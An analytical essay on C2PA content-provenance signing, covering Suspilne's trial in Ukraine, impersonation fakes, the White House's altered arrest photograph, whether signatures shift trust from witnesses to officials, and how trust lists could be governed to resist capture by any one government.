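Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, is state-owned and depends heavily on public money, but the law protects its editorial independence and it describes itself as independent. It has a more urgent reason to sign its work, because people spreading Russian disinformation have repeatedly used the names of Ukrainian news outlets. IMI, a Ukrainian media watchdog, reported on a fake video with the logo of Suspilne's Kharkiv branch that accused an abbot of gambling away parishioners' donations for restoring their church. According to Suspilne, the video was made from old photographs on the parish's Facebook page,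 and pro-Russian media posted it first. The branch's chief editor exposed the fake by pointing out the wrong typefaces, a misplaced logo and a mispronounced village name, all mistakes that a more careful forger could avoid.

The BBC had a similar experience in April 2022, when a fake BBC report blamed Ukraine for a deadly missile attack on a station in the Donbas. "The only thing we could do was tweet denials," the BBC's Laura Ellis recalled, according to IBC, a broadcasting trade publication.

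In July 2026, Suspilne launched a test version of C2PA on its website to mark its own genuine material, so that it would not have to rely only on exposing fakes. The test began with photographs. Each has a C2PA signature and a separate identity statement that names Suspilne as the publisher. Readers can open the "cr" mark beside a picture to see who published it and what changes the publisher made. The system does not yet cover audio and video, which will follow, so it could not help with a fake like the Kharkiv video.

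Other broadcasters are thinking along the same lines. The technology writer 小寺 (2026) observes in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, his report on an October 2026 conference in Tokyo, that people once expected signatures to help expose fakes, but the practical task now is to work out how to sign what is real.

Suspilne needed help to do this. The BBC's international charity paid for two cameras that support C2PA, and the certificate authority SSL.com supplied free certificates. The UK Foreign Office supported the charity's funding, according to CEETV's *BBC* (2026). Russian officials could use that British money to portray the system as a Western project, although it gives Britain no control over what Suspilne signs.

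### When a missing signature exposes an impostor

Signing helps most when someone impersonates an official or an official source. The Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian newspaper, found an account using its branding to spread a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky. The campaign falsely claimed that he had imposed sanctions on Americans including Tucker Carlson and Marjorie Taylor Greene. Litnarovych reported in *Ukraine Exposes Russian Disinformation* that another fake video, made to look like a UNITED24 Media report, showed a Ukrainian deputy defence minister who doesn't exist. A forger could copy a logo or invent a minister, but could not produce the real ministry's signature without stealing its key or deceiving a certificate authority.

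How much a viewer can learn from a missing signature depends on how consistently the ministry signs. Let q be the share of clips presented as the ministry's that are fake, and t the share of its genuine clips that reach viewers with the signature intact. If no fake carries the ministry's signature, then:

chance that an unsigned clip is fake = q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − t)]

If 5% of the clips are fake and only 10% of the genuine ones reach viewers with a signature, an unsigned clip has about a 5.5% chance of being fake, so a viewer learns almost nothing from the missing signature. If 95% of the genuine clips arrive signed, the chance rises to about 51%. A trial that covers only some of a government's content can therefore do little to expose impostors. The government would have to sign nearly everything, and platforms would have to keep the signature data. If a platform removes the data, a journalist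 can ask the ministry for its signed original.

### The White House's altered photograph

A signature is much less useful when the government publishes a false picture. On 22 January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had disrupted a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of an agent leading her away with a calm expression. About half an hour later, the White House posted an altered version on X with tears streaming down her face and, as EFF noted, darkened skin. The post did not disclose the change, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*.

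X users soon added a note under the picture describing it as "digitally altered" (PetaPixel, *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested*, 2026). Levy Armstrong then released a video of more than seven minutes that her husband had filmed during the arrest. She doesn't appear to cry at any point in it (Brook and Raza, *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, 2026). In the video, an agent who seemed to be filming her said, "We don't want to create a false narrative."

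White House officials did not deny the alteration. Deputy communications director Kaelan Dorr called the picture a meme and wrote that "the memes will continue". Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, told Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, that people who spend a lot of time online would instantly recognise it as a meme but their grandparents might not. The defence is weak because the White House's other memes were mostly cartoonish, while this picture was realistic enough that people could see the change only by comparing the two versions, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*.

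If the White House had signed the picture in its own name, a validator would have confirmed that the White House published it, which nobody disputed. The file would have passed every check, because nobody had changed it after the White House signed it.

A full edit record would have revealed more. If Noem's photograph had carried credentials and the White House had edited it in a program that supports C2PA, the new manifest could have listed the original as an ingredient, recorded the edit and perhaps included a thumbnail showing the calm face. But viewers would have seen this only if X had kept the data and they had opened it.

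The White House could also have hidden the edit by removing the earlier data and signing again, which IPTC advises newspapers to do when protecting sources. The new signature would have been just as valid.

Only a rule could have forced disclosure, and NOTUS found no general federal law on images altered without the subject's consent. In the EU, a public authority would normally have to label such a picture if it was a deepfake made with AI. It isn't certain that the White House used AI, because The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) got contradictory results from Google's watermark check. Even a label might not have stopped people from sharing the picture. In research summarised by *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels that disclosed only AI involvement reduced belief in misleading posts but had little effect on people's intention to engage with them.

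### The argument about officials and witnesses

Noem's post and the husband's video exposed the alteration without anyone checking a signature. An official picture won't always be so easy to disprove. Suppose the interior ministry answers the protest photograph with a signed police video that begins just after the officer strikes the demonstrator. Every frame is real, and validators report the video as Trusted. A bystander's phone video shows the blow, but it is unsigned.

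The argument that signing helps the ministry at the bystander's expense has five premises:

1. Governments and other large institutions can sign what they publish.
2. Many witnesses can't sign their footage, or can't do so safely.
3. Viewers notice whether a picture or video has credentials.
4. Viewers find material with credentials more believable.
5. Viewers treat missing credentials as a reason for doubt.

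If all five are true, signing could shift belief from witnesses to officials even when every signature is genuine. Kherraz (2025) makes part of this case in *On-Device Watermarking*, arguing that C2PA mainly serves institutions and people who already trust them, that authoritarian governments could use it to spread propaganda, and that it doesn't help establish whether a stranger's video is real.

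### Who is able to sign?

Large institutions can sign their content, but it isn't cheap. Even Suspilne, a national broadcaster, relied on donated equipment and free certificates. A local newspaper or town council might struggle to sign its content, so the gap in who can sign is partly between rich and poor institutions.

Signing photographs is becoming easier for witnesses. Kherraz expected that a certificate authority would have to verify strangers, but C2PA now gives its signing certificates to products, so a bystander with a Google Pixel 10 can take a signed photograph without proving who she is. A supported iPhone can also sign photographs if she has turned on Apple's Reference Image mode. On Samsung's Galaxy S25, according to IPTC, the credentials apply to images edited with AI, so an unedited photograph of the police could have none.

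Kherraz proposes putting a signing chip beside the sensor in every camera, phone and microphone. This would narrow the gap between officials and witnesses for new recordings. He acknowledges that a fixed key could link a witness's pictures, so he suggests giving each device a set of keys to choose from at random. A witness with an old phone, or one afraid to leave any signature, would still need a newspaper willing to sign and publish her footage.

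### Do people notice and believe the labels?

The argument is weakest here because few people currently see credentials. Young and colleagues found that platforms display provenance in very different ways, which makes it hard to understand. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues also note that little is known about whether users engage with or understand such labels. Signed official videos can't have much effect on witnesses until more platforms show which videos are signed.

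When people do see the labels, they seem to believe them. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in the United States, Britain and Norway. Each participant saw six previews of news articles with images, either with a C2PA label at one of three levels of detail or with no label. The labels made images seem more transparent and credible, and increased trust in the news source. FORRT, a group that promotes reliable research, lists the study with 6,114 participants and a call for independent replication.

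The experiment concerned news organisations, and the effect might be smaller for a government. Someone who distrusts the interior ministry could accept that it signed the police video and still think the video was misleading, while a viewer who trusts the ministry might take the label as further proof.

### Does "unsigned" come to mean "doubtful"?

Incomplete credentials can make people doubt honest material. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) tested social media posts on 595 people in the United States and Britain. Provenance information often made them more suspicious of deceptive pictures, but when it was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest ones. This comes close to supporting the argument's last premise, although a visible warning about faulty credentials may worry people more than no label would.

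Research on other labels shows that people also draw conclusions about unlabelled items. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make those without warnings seem more credible. *Unspectacular Feed* summarises an experiment in which AI labels made participants more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images.

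This effect could help the bystander, because her unlabelled video might look more genuine beside clips labelled as AI. Labels that mark genuine material could instead make her video look less genuine. That is an inference from research on warnings, and it may not apply equally to everyone. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) found in exploratory analyses of a German experiment with Instagram-style posts that people's internet skills and age were associated with how authentic they thought images were.

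C2PA replies that nobody should draw conclusions about a file purely from missing credentials. The formula supports this advice while few witnesses sign. If 5% of supposed witness videos are fake and none of the genuine ones are signed, an unsigned video still has a 5% chance of being fake. If half of the genuine ones arrived signed, that chance would rise to about 9.5%, and if 90% did, to about 34%. Missing credentials would then be some evidence of fakery, but about two-thirds of the unsigned videos would still be genuine. Those genuine videos would probably come disproportionately from people with old phones or good reasons to hide.

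Telling people to ignore missing credentials may not work either. The implied truth effect persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

Some of C2PA's supporters also encourage the conclusion that C2PA warns against. IPTC hopes that the absence of C2PA data will eventually be enough to indicate that content "might not be trustworthy", although it acknowledges that many tools remove the data for legitimate reasons. A Suspilne producer said that its original content could now "be quickly distinguished from synthetic content", but the signature distinguishes Suspilne's pictures from everyone else's, including real photographs by Ukrainian civilians.

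*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) defends prioritizing official announcements, election information and evidence, because provenance can increase confidence in verified material even if most of the internet remains unverified. That is a good reason for governments to sign. But when a police video conflicts with a bystander's, viewers who trust the police video slightly more because of its label may side with the ministry, even if they would have believed the bystander's video on its own.

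A newsroom's signature can't fully protect witnesses from this kind of doubt. Ukrinform's *Russia spreads fake news alleging Ukraine hires actresses for news reports* describes how Russian propaganda called a woman from Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine, an actress after she spoke publicly about being raped in 2022. Ukrinform, a state news agency, confirmed her identity and reported that journalists had identified the Russian soldier allegedly responsible. In July 2026, a deepfake on TikTok showed an invented Sumy resident complaining that the authorities refused to repair the water supply (LB.ua, 2026). If Suspilne signed an interview with the woman, viewers could confirm that the recording was Suspilne's, but they would still need reporters to establish that she was a real witness.

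## What arrangements would keep any one government from taking control?

A government can capture a trust list most easily when one organisation controls the list and must obey that government's laws. C2PA could reduce this risk by changing who governs it, or changing how the lists work so that no single organisation has the final say. The main candidates to govern it are an industry coalition like the current one, a coalition in which civil society groups have guaranteed powers, and a formal international body in which states have a voice.

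### Leaving companies in charge

An industry coalition can fix a fault without waiting for a treaty, because members such as Google, Sony and Adobe make the phones, cameras and editing software that have to support the standard. Large companies also sell in many countries, so most governments can threaten only part of their income. Browser makers blocked Kazakhstan's certificate about a month after the interception began, without needing any government's permission.

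But companies have little reason to risk a large market to protect a small newspaper. The coalition also protects people less well from the United States than from Kazakhstan, because American law governs C2PA and most of its steering members are American. If the US government pressed those members to keep a foreign signer off the list, the others could not outvote them.

C2PA describes its conformance program as "risk-based, transparent and unbiased", but steering members such as Google oversee the program's rules and also put their own products through it.

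### Giving civil society a formal role

C2PA already has some civil society members, including WITNESS. *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025), WITNESS's account of its own experience, explains that the group joined in 2021, early enough to help shape C2PA's structure.

WITNESS first contributed to C2PA's guiding principles, which cover privacy, the needs of users around the world, and checking the standard for possible misuse. It could then object to a proposed feature by citing a principle the companies had already accepted, without arguing again about whether human rights mattered. The paper gives no example of C2PA dropping or changing a feature as a result.

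WITNESS also pushed for a Threats and Harms Task Force, which it co-chairs. The task force looks for security weaknesses in the standard and for ways that people could misuse it. WITNESS led the work on its harm assessment and held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. The assessment lists 38 potential harms in four groups, illustrated here with examples from C2PA's December 2021 version:

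- **Denial of consequential services:** people with old devices can't use the tools.
- **Infringement on human rights:** a government tracks dissidents through databases of stored manifests.
- **Erosion of social and democratic structures:** audiences trust large publishers that sign their work and doubt small ones that can't.
- **Physical harm or emotional and psychological distress:** someone uses signed media to implicate an innocent person in violence.

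The 2021 version also warned that governments might use C2PA to enforce laws on journalists' identities, and that people might have no way to contest a misleading result, but the task force had no power to prevent these harms. The assessment relied partly on letting small and community publishers sign with certificates they had made themselves, so that they wouldn't be shut out. At that time, C2PA didn't require validators to use any particular trust list.

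Version 2.0 of the standard, released in January 2024, reversed this. Validators now have to recognise C2PA's list, and a self-made certificate counts as trusted only if a validator's developer or user has chosen to accept it. The change was reasonable because anyone can make a certificate in the BBC's name, but C2PA acknowledges in its later harm assessment that individuals and small organisations may face higher barriers to signing their own content.

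Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory acknowledge that their influence is limited. They write that it is "still too early to tell" whether C2PA will give these harms enough priority when commercial pressures discourage it. Much of the assessment's advice is not binding, so companies can ignore it or cite it as evidence that they have already dealt with human rights concerns.

One proposal, still conceptual in June 2025, is an oversight body for products that follow the technical rules but still harm people. It would be independent of C2PA, CAs and the companies that use the standard, and its members would come from different parts of the world. It would have a public charter and processes open to review and appeal, and could recommend that a CA revoke a certificate.

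Civil society groups would have more power if they also had votes. Contested decisions in C2PA's steering committee need 75% of the votes. If four groups joined the eleven current members, a decision would need 12 of the 15 votes, so the four could block it together. Three could not, because the eleven companies would hold 79% of the votes.

Governments could also try to control the guaranteed seats. Somebody has to choose which groups fill them, and Russia's Global Fact-Checking Network shows how easily a state can set up an organisation that looks independent. Genuine groups depend on grants and visas that governments can withhold. The oversight body's remit would also need careful wording, because the paper suggests that it could act against "unlawful" products, and software that hides a photographer's identity may be unlawful in the countries where photographers need it most.

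### ISO, JPEG Trust and the ITU

A formal international body would give a say to countries that have no company on C2PA's steering committee. The closest so far is ISO 22144, a project to turn Content Credentials into an international standard. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. Some, such as Germany's DIN, are private associations, while China's is a government agency.

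According to DIN's *Authenticity of information*, the project began in October 2024 under a committee that deals with document formats, and produced a draft in January 2025. ISO then put a draft to its members for comments and a vote. A draft at this stage needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote (ISO, 2026). C2PA uses the same threshold for contested decisions, but ISO's voters represent countries instead of companies. If 40 countries voted, 11 could block the draft.

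The final standard does not appear to have been published yet, although the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) expected ISO approval by 2025 or 2026. ASIS&T, an association of information scientists, voted "No" because the draft cited outdated versions of other standards. The association's comments in *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* don't mention who should control the trust list. Even if the draft passes, an ISO standard would describe how the technology works, and somebody would still have to run the list.

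The catalogue of the Serbian standards institute (ISS) lists two related projects that are also under way. *ISO/CD 32008* covers Content Credentials in PDF files. *ISO/IEC CD 26080-1*, which went to a committee vote in February 2026, describes a vocabulary for media authenticity. It includes terms related to media forgery, which legislators could later copy into laws.

JPEG Trust, from the committee behind the JPEG image format, is more flexible because it lets each newspaper, court or other user choose the rules for judging a file. Software collects facts about the file, such as whether its signature verifies, compares them with the user's chosen rules, called a "trust profile", and produces a trust report. Two users can apply different profiles to the same picture, so JPEG Trust doesn't need a central body to judge files, though a government ministry could also write a profile. A draft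 from ISO/IEC includes an annex on how JPEG Trust relates to Content Credentials.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, brings many of these organisations together in a group on authenticity standards. ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* traces the group to a workshop in May 2024. An ITU paper lists participants including ISO, C2PA, WITNESS, the companies DataTrails and Deep Media, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. The group discusses priorities, maps existing standards and looks for gaps, so it has no obvious power to decide which signatures are trusted.

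Legitimacy is the best reason to give an international body that power. A government can dismiss a list run by American companies as foreign interference, but would find it harder to dismiss one it had helped approve. But the governments with the strongest motives to interfere would also get votes.

Another United Nations agency already runs a directory through which states share the certificates they use to sign electronic passports. This works because each state is the proper authority on its own passports. The same reason does not apply to content provenance, because a state is not the proper authority on questions such as whether its police struck a demonstrator.

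### Spreading control over the lists

Whoever governs the system, technical and institutional safeguards could limit what they can do alone.

**Using several trust lists** is already possible to some extent. C2PA's security guidance requires all validators to recognise C2PA's list but lets developers add others. A validator can also offer a private "address book", where users save signers they trust. Paquin has drafted a broader system in which a platform, a program or an individual user selects from lists that different organisations publish.

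Paquin's model is a pandemic-era list of more than 600 issuers of vaccination records in various countries. The list stored a web address for each issuer, and software fetched the issuer's current keys from that address every day, so issuers could change their keys without waiting for someone to update the list. But a government that controls its country's domain names could take over an exiled newspaper's address and publish its own keys there.

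The case for **public logs** of certificates and list changes is mostly inferred from the web's Certificate Transparency, although the vaccination list was also open to public audit. C2PA publishes its current list, and a permanent log could also record every addition, removal and revocation with its date. C2PA lets a revocation apply from a particular time, so a CA under pressure could backdate one to before an embarrassing picture was taken. The log would help expose this. It should probably cover CAs and publishers but not individual cameras, because police could also search a record of every camera's certificates.

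**Approval in several countries** is also an inference. Suppose five organisations in different countries each hold a key, and validators accept a change to the trust list only if three of the five have signed it. A government would have to control three organisations to force a change, and also three to block one. In general, if a change needs k of n signatures, forcing it takes k organisations and blocking it takes n − k + 1. If C2PA required four of the five signatures, forcing a change would take four organisations, but any two could block the removal of a CA that was issuing false certificates.

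Emergencies would need a separate rule, because a stolen key can do a lot of damage while five organisations confer. Any one of the five could be allowed to suspend an entry for three days. The entry would then return automatically unless two others agreed to remove it.

The internet's domain name system has a similar arrangement. At least three of seven volunteers from various countries normally have to take part, at one of two secure sites, before the key that secures the system's root can be used. Both sites are in the United States, however, so the volunteers' nationalities don't put the key beyond American jurisdiction. To avoid the same weakness, C2PA would have to spread its people, legal entities and equipment across countries.

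**Published reasons and appeals** exist in part. IPTC normally gives a publisher 30 days to fix a problem, and WITNESS wants the processes of its proposed oversight body to be open to appeal. A stronger rule, again an inference, would require C2PA or a CA to tell the signer the reasons for a decision, and which authority had requested it, before it took effect. Someone outside that authority's country would hear the appeal. If a court prohibited disclosure, the public log could at least record that a legal order existed.

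**Independent testing of detectors** also exists in part, though some suppliers' contracts limit what researchers can publish. Universities in three countries could each run a sealed copy of the same detector and compare their results with the operator's, to catch an operator that changes the result for a single picture. This safeguard is an inference, and it would weaken security because an attacker could steal and study any of the extra copies.

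### An exiled newspaper

Suppose a newspaper has moved its staff abroad after reporting on police violence, but its company is still registered at home. The newspaper is on IPTC's list and has a publisher certificate from an American CA. The home government removes the company from its register, asks the CA to revoke the certificate, and orders phone makers to use a national trust list on phones sold in the country.

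| Safeguard | Company struck off | Certificate revoked | National list on phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several lists | Another list could accept different proof of identity | Another list could accept a certificate from a different CA | Works only if users can still choose |
| Public logs | No effect | Expose the revocation and its date | Expose the newspaper's absence only if the ministry publishes its list |
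| Approval in several countries | Could stop removal from a shared list | Can't stop the CA from revoking | No effect |
| Reasons and appeals | Give the newspaper time to register abroad | Could stop the revocation | Little effect without independent courts |
| Detector testing | No effect | No effect | No effect |

No safeguard can stop a government from changing its own company register. A newspaper can limit the damage by setting up a second company abroad before it needs one, then using its old private key to sign the new company's certificate. The signature would show that whoever held the old key approved the change, and IPTC could accept it as evidence that the same newspaper was continuing under a new company. The signature would be much less convincing if police had raided the old office and might have copied the key.

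The request to the foreign CA would look routine. The government could supply a genuine extract from the register showing that the company no longer exists, and the CA might not know why. A notice period and an appeal would help most here, because the newspaper could respond by showing its foreign registration. If the CA still revoked the certificate, the newspaper would need a new one from a CA in a different country, and IPTC would have to add that certificate to the list.

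In the meantime, the newspaper's new pictures could still be Trusted, since the program that signs them has its own certificate, but they would lack a verified publisher. Its older pictures should keep their verified publisher if time-stamps show that they predate the revocation, but validators would have to apply this rule to the newspaper's own signature as well as the program's.

The order to phone makers is the hardest step to stop. If a phone maker dropped C2PA's list, C2PA could refuse to certify the phone's validator, because all validators must recognise the list. But C2PA's security guidance allows a validator that is "purpose-built" for a limited set of sources to include only the certificate authorities those sources use. A ministry could describe its validator that way, or do without C2PA's approval. Readers could use a foreign validator on the web until the government blocked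 it.

Clear labelling might still help. C2PA's technical specification calls a certificate "untrusted" if it is on none of the validator's applicable lists. It allows software to record the address of the list it used, but doesn't require this. If C2PA made the record compulsory and phones displayed the list's name, readers would see that the newspaper was missing from the ministry's list, and not just that its picture was "untrusted". The newspaper would still be verified abroad, but not at home, where many of the readers it most wants to reach would be.

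Detector testing would become useful if the ministry then announced that software had identified the newspaper's footage as AI-generated.

### The cost of having many lists

A validator needs a rule for when lists disagree. Suppose each of five lists has an independent 5% chance of having been captured by a hostile government. If the validator trusts a signer that appears on any list, there is about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that a captured list could let in a forger. If it requires a signer to appear on all five, there is the same chance that a captured list could exclude an honest newspaper. If it requires three of the five, the government would need to capture three lists to do either, and the chance falls to about 0.1%.

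The real risk would be higher, because one country's sanctions could affect several lists at once. A small newspaper would also have to apply to at least three lists, and perhaps pay for each.

Having many lists means that a government that takes over one doesn't control them all, but it also makes a national list look normal. If every phone uses the same international list, a ministry that demands another one is asking for an exception, and phone makers can cite the common rule when they refuse. If phones already offer a dozen lists, the ministry only has to ask for its own to be the default, which most people will probably never change.

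C2PA could reduce this problem by forbidding certified validators to drop its own list or IPTC's for any purpose, while letting users and governments add others. A ministry could then vouch for its own signers but could not make the exiled newspaper look unverified. It could still vouch for a forger, so phones would need to show which list had accepted each signature. Phone makers that sell in many countries might follow such a rule to keep their certification, but a manufacturer that sold only in its home country could ignore it.
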